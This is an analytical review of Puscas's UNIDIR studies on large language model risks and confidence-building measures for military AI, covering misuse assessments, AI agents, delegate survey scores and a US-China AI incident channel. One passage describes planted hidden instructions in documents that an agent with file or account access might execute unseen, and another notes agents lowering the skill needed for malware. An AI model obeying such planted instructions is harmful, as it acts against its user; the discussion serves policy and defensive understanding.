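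Puscas concludes that fine-tuning cannot easily fix these problems. Her footnote makes that less certain, because Rivera and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models and acknowledged that particular prompts or fine-tuning could have made them safer or more escalatory. The experiment is a good reason not to use an ordinary chatbot in place of a general, but it is much weaker evidence about a model trained for that role.

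### Biological weapons, cyber-attacks and disinformation

Puscas is cautious about misuse and warns against exaggerating what either the models or their users can do. She reports that current forecasts found LLMs to be of limited use for biological weapons. An OpenAI evaluation found mild improvements in the accuracy and completeness of people's work that did not appear statistically significant, and RAND found that LLMs did not make attack plans more viable. Puscas contrasts these findings with a study by Anthropic, which found that its model could produce harmful expert-level information in some areas and that such abilities tended to grow with model size.

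Her conclusion was fair in 2024, but the evidence for it dates quickly. An improvement that is not statistically significant may still be real, and RAND looked only at planning. OpenAI and RAND both published in January 2024, so their results are no grounds for reassurance about the models of late 2026. Her more durable point is that such weapons take more than information, because they are hard to produce, store and spread. She also warned that future models able to interpret images could give more practical help.

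She also judged that LLMs had limited ability to create sophisticated malware. Public sources contain few advanced examples for a model to learn from, and an attacker must also be able to exploit a weakness in the target. She was more concerned that LLMs would help less skilled attackers with simpler malware and could write convincing personalised messages to trick people into giving up information or access.

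Puscas left open how much people were using LLMs for disinformation. The models can rewrite a false story for different audiences, but false stories were already very cheap to produce. Companies' safety filters do not stop someone who uses an open model, and adapting such a model can save money even in a small campaign. Training a model from scratch would make economic sense only for a campaign that needs millions of messages, though some states could probably afford it anyway.

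She proposes three actions:

- continue and expand discussions between governments, academics and industry;
- strengthen research on AI safety and security, including through national AI strategies;
- bring LLMs into existing international talks, such as those on biological weapons and on information and communications technologies.

Using existing talks is the most practical of these, because governments already send delegations to them. But Puscas does not suggest how governments would find out that a risk had grown. She explains in the primer that evaluators usually test a model's abilities after training and may miss some that better prompting brings out later. That would be a good argument for testing models repeatedly while they are in use, but she does not recommend doing so.

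### The agents she left out

The primer is most dated because it leaves out "autonomous LLMs", which can take action in the real world and even control robots. Puscas excludes them in a footnote as an area of "relatively limited research thus far". This was a reasonable limit for a short introduction in 2024, but these systems, now generally called AI agents, soon became a subject of their own.

Her programme at UNIDIR held an event on AI agents at UN headquarters in New York on 31 October 2025, together with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. It is unclear whether Puscas took part, because neither the organisers' notices nor the description of the recording on UN Web TV lists the speakers. In its notice, *From intelligence to agency* (2025), UNIDIR describes agents as systems that assess their environment, make decisions based on internal goals and act without human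 instruction at every step.

Interest in AI agents grew in 2026. In February, at a summit on military AI in Spain, Vincent Boulanin discussed whether agents pose fundamentally new challenges for peace and security, according to SIPRI. In April, Puscas's former employer, the GCSP, published Rickli and Knappe's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026). They describe AI changing from a "passive, supportive tool" into something that increasingly chooses and carries out actions for its user. In November, UNIDIR published *Agentic AI and International Security* (2026), which covers agents' capabilities, their risks and possible ways to govern them.

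Agents weaken Puscas's judgement about malicious software in particular. She reasoned that an attacker who has written the code still has to make it work against a particular target. This is a serious obstacle for someone using a chatbot that only returns text, but an agent can run a program, find out why it failed and try again, so the attacker needs less skill. LLMs have also become much better at programming since 2024. Her assessment is still useful as a record of that year, but governments should not rely on it now.

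Hidden instructions also become more dangerous with AI agents. If an attacker plants one in a document, a chatbot that reads it may give its user a false answer, which the user can still question. An agent with access to the user's files or accounts might carry out the instruction before anyone sees it. Puscas foresaw that new applications could make this vulnerability worse.

Puscas's 2023 report prepares readers better for agents, although it is mainly about weapons. In it, she warned that an AI system could work as designed and still do something very different from what a commander would have chosen, and that machines could act too fast for people to intervene. UNIDIR raises the same concern about speed with agents, which can make and carry out coordinated decisions faster than operators can observe and respond. An operator supervising them could have even less time than the ten seconds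 the Patriot crews had.

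## Confidence-building measures for AI

Puscas mapped the risks of AI so that governments could discuss how to reduce them together. Her 2023 report was the middle part of a UNIDIR project on confidence-building measures (CBMs). She opened the project with a framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and closed it in July 2024 with a longer study of the same name, subtitled *A Multilateral Perspective*. The study reports what a group of state delegates thought of ten possible measures.

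### Hotlines, observers and inspections

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link between their leaders for use in a crisis, and they used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed to restrict some military activities in international waters and to give notice of naval exercises. Diplomats took up the term "confidence-building measures" after the Helsinki conference of 1975. There, 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to exchange information about major military activities and let others observe them. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm made such measures verifiable, and a 1990 agreement in Vienna included on-site inspections.

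Puscas concludes from this history that rivals can make an accidental war less likely without settling their disputes or giving up a technology. She accepts that CBMs often disappoint. States have carried out only some of what they promised, deceived each other, or changed course when their domestic politics changed.

Confidence-building measures are harder to apply to AI than to troops or missiles. Inspectors can count the tanks at an exercise, but they cannot tell how a drone's software will behave by looking at the drone. Puscas's own reasons begin with AI's range of uses. A fault that sends supplies to the wrong place need not alarm anyone abroad, but one that makes an air-defence system fire at something harmless could. Governments also have fewer places to negotiate, because no treaty covers military AI as treaties cover biological weapons and outer space. And armed forces that fear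 falling behind may cut testing short.

Puscas considers a blanket ban on AI unrealistic and prefers measures that states can adopt one at a time. They could start with a single dangerous area, such as nuclear operations, or with general guidance on protecting AI systems from hackers, and add more if the first steps build trust. Voluntary measures are hard to enforce, but she points out that governments have sometimes been more willing to join them for that reason.

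By 2024 Puscas had asked UNIDIR's specialists in other fields what had gone wrong with confidence-building measures there. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to report on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. She found that most do not report consistently, partly because they lack trained staff but mostly because they are unwilling. A state whose agencies fail to coordinate may also submit a false report by mistake and appear to be hiding a weapons programme. The reporting forms also risk falling behind the science, and forms about AI would clearly face the same risk.

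Cyber diplomacy shows how slowly even a simple confidence-building measure can develop. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) traces the idea of a directory of national contacts to reports by UN experts in 2013 and 2015. In 2023 a UN working group was still recommending exercises to practise using one. If a directory for AI incidents took ten years, its designers would not know which systems it would have to handle.

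### Risks first, then states

The framing paper divided the project into two phases, first mapping the risks and then consulting on what to do about them. Puscas wanted to start with the risks because each technical community studies the failures it knows best, which leaves diplomats without an overview. This order makes sense because the right measure depends on the risk. Governments that worry about misreading each other need a way to talk, but if they worry about unreliable software, comparing their testing might help more.

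The phases were less closely connected than the plan suggests. In the 2024 study, Puscas asks which CBMs could address miscalculation, escalation and the other risk categories she mapped, but she leaves the answer to future talks. Her list of CBMs does not match each measure to a risk. She had also planned dialogues with a wide range of participants, but the consultation she reported was with states.

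### What the delegates preferred

UNIDIR held the workshop behind closed doors in late May 2024. Delegates from all the UN's regional groups spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. Puscas does not state how many delegates or countries took part.

The delegates scored 16 ways of carrying out the ten measures. They did this twice, first for political acceptability and then for expected impact, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The average scores were:

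| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Raise the risks of AI in other disarmament bodies | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish good practice on testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
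| Hold military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Pay for training in the legal review of weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Strengthen domestic controls on proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Support civilian research on AI safety | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Publish how a state conducts legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
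| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create an international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

National strategies were the most acceptable option. A government can write one without anyone else's agreement, and delegates whose countries already had one were endorsing work that only other countries would have to do. Puscas also attributes the result to how little strategies demand politically, and she notes that delegates expected them to have less impact.

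Agreeing on principles for the riskiest uses, possibly including a promise not to use AI in some of them, ranked first for expected impact but eleventh for acceptability. Puscas calls the difference marginal, but no other option's impact score exceeds its acceptability score by as much. She attributes the difference to the political commitment this option implies. Military talks, which commit a government only to talking, scored well on both measures.

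Delegates liked new institutions least. Puscas suggests that they feared duplicating existing work and that small delegations could not staff another forum. One participant wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Even so, some delegates gave a new international mechanism high scores.

Participants in the discussion generally agreed that CBMs were worth pursuing and could begin before anyone regulates AI, but delegates were less sure where to start. Regional organisations had done well with CBMs for cybersecurity, but some delegates warned that small groups would develop their own standards and find it "impossible" to turn them into common ones later. Others worried that AI has no agreed definition, and participants replied that states had agreed on CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. Several delegates wanted help for countries that do not develop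 AI, and some thought that talk of CBMs might exaggerate AI's dangers and neglect its benefits.

### How much the scores can show

Puscas describes the results as illustrative and says that a larger group might have answered differently. The results are precise enough to separate the clear favourites from the least popular ideas, at least among delegates willing to spend a day or so on the subject, but not to support fine comparisons. If twenty people voted, one delegate changing a 2 to a 4 would move the average by 0.1. Puscas offers two explanations for why delegates preferred international work on proliferation to domestic work, but the scores differ by only 0.2 for acceptability and 0.1 for impact.

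A bigger problem is that averages can hide opposition from a state whose consent is essential. Participants observed that CBMs have usually been agreements between adversaries. A hotline, for example, needs the consent of both states it connects, however many others approve. A measure could score 3.5 in this survey even if one major military power rejected it outright, and readers cannot check because of the rule against naming speakers. Puscas may have had no choice about the rule, since delegates would probably have been less frank without it.

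### A drone crosses the border

Puscas describes each measure in a line or two. In the framing paper, she mentions a drone that accidentally enters a neighbour's airspace when tensions are high. Suppose two neighbouring states adopt her proposal for regular talks between their armed forces and meet every year. Officers from the first state explain that their border drones navigate by AI, carry no weapons, and will turn back if they lose their position. Officers from the second state explain how their air-defence units treat an unidentified aircraft. Each side gives the other a duty officer's phone number and, as Puscas proposes, passes on what it has learned to its own forces.

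Months later, a drone crosses the border. The air-defence commander might have assumed that it was spying or that an attack had begun, but because of the talks, the commander knows that it could also be lost, what a lost drone should do next and whom to telephone. This reduces the risk of miscalculation and gives people more time before anyone escalates.

The first state could still send a drone to spy and then blame the software. It would also have good reason not to reveal what makes its drones stray, because the neighbour could exploit the weakness. Puscas reproduces a test from a UN expert group on outer space: who can confirm that a state has carried out a measure, and how? Here, each side can confirm that the meetings take place and that someone answers the telephone, but not that the other has described its software truthfully. The measure would therefore help two states that both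 want to avoid an accidental clash, but not a state whose neighbour intends to deceive it.

### Armies or AI companies?

Puscas's framing paper draws on work by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2021 they proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. As Puscas summarises it, the agreement would set rules of acceptable behaviour for autonomous military systems, have states share information about where they deploy them, and open communication channels between armed forces. Like her, Horowitz and Scharre focused mainly on governments. Their proposal is more specific than most of the measures she lists and would suit rivals whose forces meet regularly, whereas she wanted a process open to every UN member, including those without such systems.

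A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab focused much more on the companies that build AI. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues wrote up its results, which concern foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Some of the participants' six proposals are familiar from diplomacy, such as crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. Others came from existing industry practice, including documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, marks that identify AI-generated content, and joint attempts to make a model produce harmful or unwanted output. Companies could adopt several of these measures without waiting for governments to agree.

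But a company cannot promise how an army will use its model, and an army may know little about how the model fails unless the company tells it. Puscas says little about this dependence in her list, although she reports one view from the workshop that AI requires states to work with industry. She also gives a precedent from outer space, where talks between states stalled and companies worked out their own best practices, which she calls "unofficial CBMs".

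UNIDIR has since turned to companies, offering them voluntary guidelines in its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Its director, Robin Geiss, defended the approach in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), arguing that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable. But closer involvement gives companies more chances to shape rules in their own favour, a risk known as regulatory capture. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) suggests how states can limit this risk while still consulting industry.

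### A substitute for a treaty?

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have been wary of CBMs. In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that CBMs should not replace a legally binding instrument. Pakistan argued in 2023 that CBMs make sense as a complement to binding rules. The United Kingdom replied the same year that a treaty could not adequately reduce risks and build confidence, that CBMs would not prevent a later treaty, and that states would need CBMs to implement one.

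Puscas records this exchange in footnotes and takes a middle position. She wrote in 2022 that CBMs cannot replace arms control treaties, and added in 2024 that CBMs can exist with or without them.

Britain showed in its reply that CBMs and a treaty are compatible, but it did not address delay. A government that opposes a treaty can present a few CBMs as enough progress. Türkiye told the GGE in 2023 that it should take a "step-by-step approach" and give CBMs priority, the order that treaty supporters have reason to fear. Still, opponents can block a treaty in the GGE whether or not anyone proposes a CBM, so refusing CBMs would give up a modest benefit without bringing binding rules closer.

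The complaint that nobody can verify voluntary measures is harder to answer. Puscas argues that voluntary practices can become political obligations, and she cites the stern reactions when states suddenly stopped reporting on their nuclear activities after decades of doing so. This precedent is of limited relevance to AI, which has no such history of reporting. Her account of the biological weapons forms also shows that states can neglect a voluntary duty for years. As with the border drones, the complaint is strongest where a state describes its own software, and weaker for hotlines and joint exercises.

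### What states have taken up

National strategies have gained support most easily. The blueprint from the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, stresses their importance. Puscas notes that the UN Secretary-General had already recommended them in 2023, so the blueprint is not evidence of her influence.

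In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which took the discussion well beyond autonomous weapons. States had until 11 April 2025 to submit their views for a report by the Secretary-General, according to Afina and Persi Paoli (2025). The resolution started a worldwide exchange of opinions, which is at most a very light CBM. Regional talks continued alongside it. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR attended five consultations in 2025 and wrote them up in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). The 2024 workshop was divided over whether talks should be regional or global, but in practice both are now taking place.

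UNIDIR has kept working on the subject. It met with a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the two exchanged good practice on CBMs for military AI (UNIDIR, 2026). The centre takes part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, the kind of exchange that scored 3.5 for acceptability in Puscas's survey. In September 2026 UNIDIR published Lopez Conte's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), which returns to the comparison with cybersecurity for lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence building. The following month UNIDIR announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers, though ABC News found Geiss vague about what the forum would do.

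The closest thing to a new CBM between rivals came from outside the UN. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also scheduled AI talks for November. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe the original proposal as a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that threaten national security, and name mistrust and competition among the obstacles.

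According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese statement referred to "AI incidents". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two governments seem to mean the same thing here, but an alert system depends on both sides agreeing on what they have to report. In 2013, European states thought differences in terminology serious enough to make the exchange of national terms one of their first cyber confidence-building measures.

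No known document connects the alert channel between the United States and China with Puscas's project, and the idea of a hotline is sixty years older than her study. The channel does fit her account of how CBMs usually begin, with a limited, practical step between adversaries. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on 12 November that the two countries were still developing it. They also planned to exchange good practice on testing advanced models, which resembles another item on her list.
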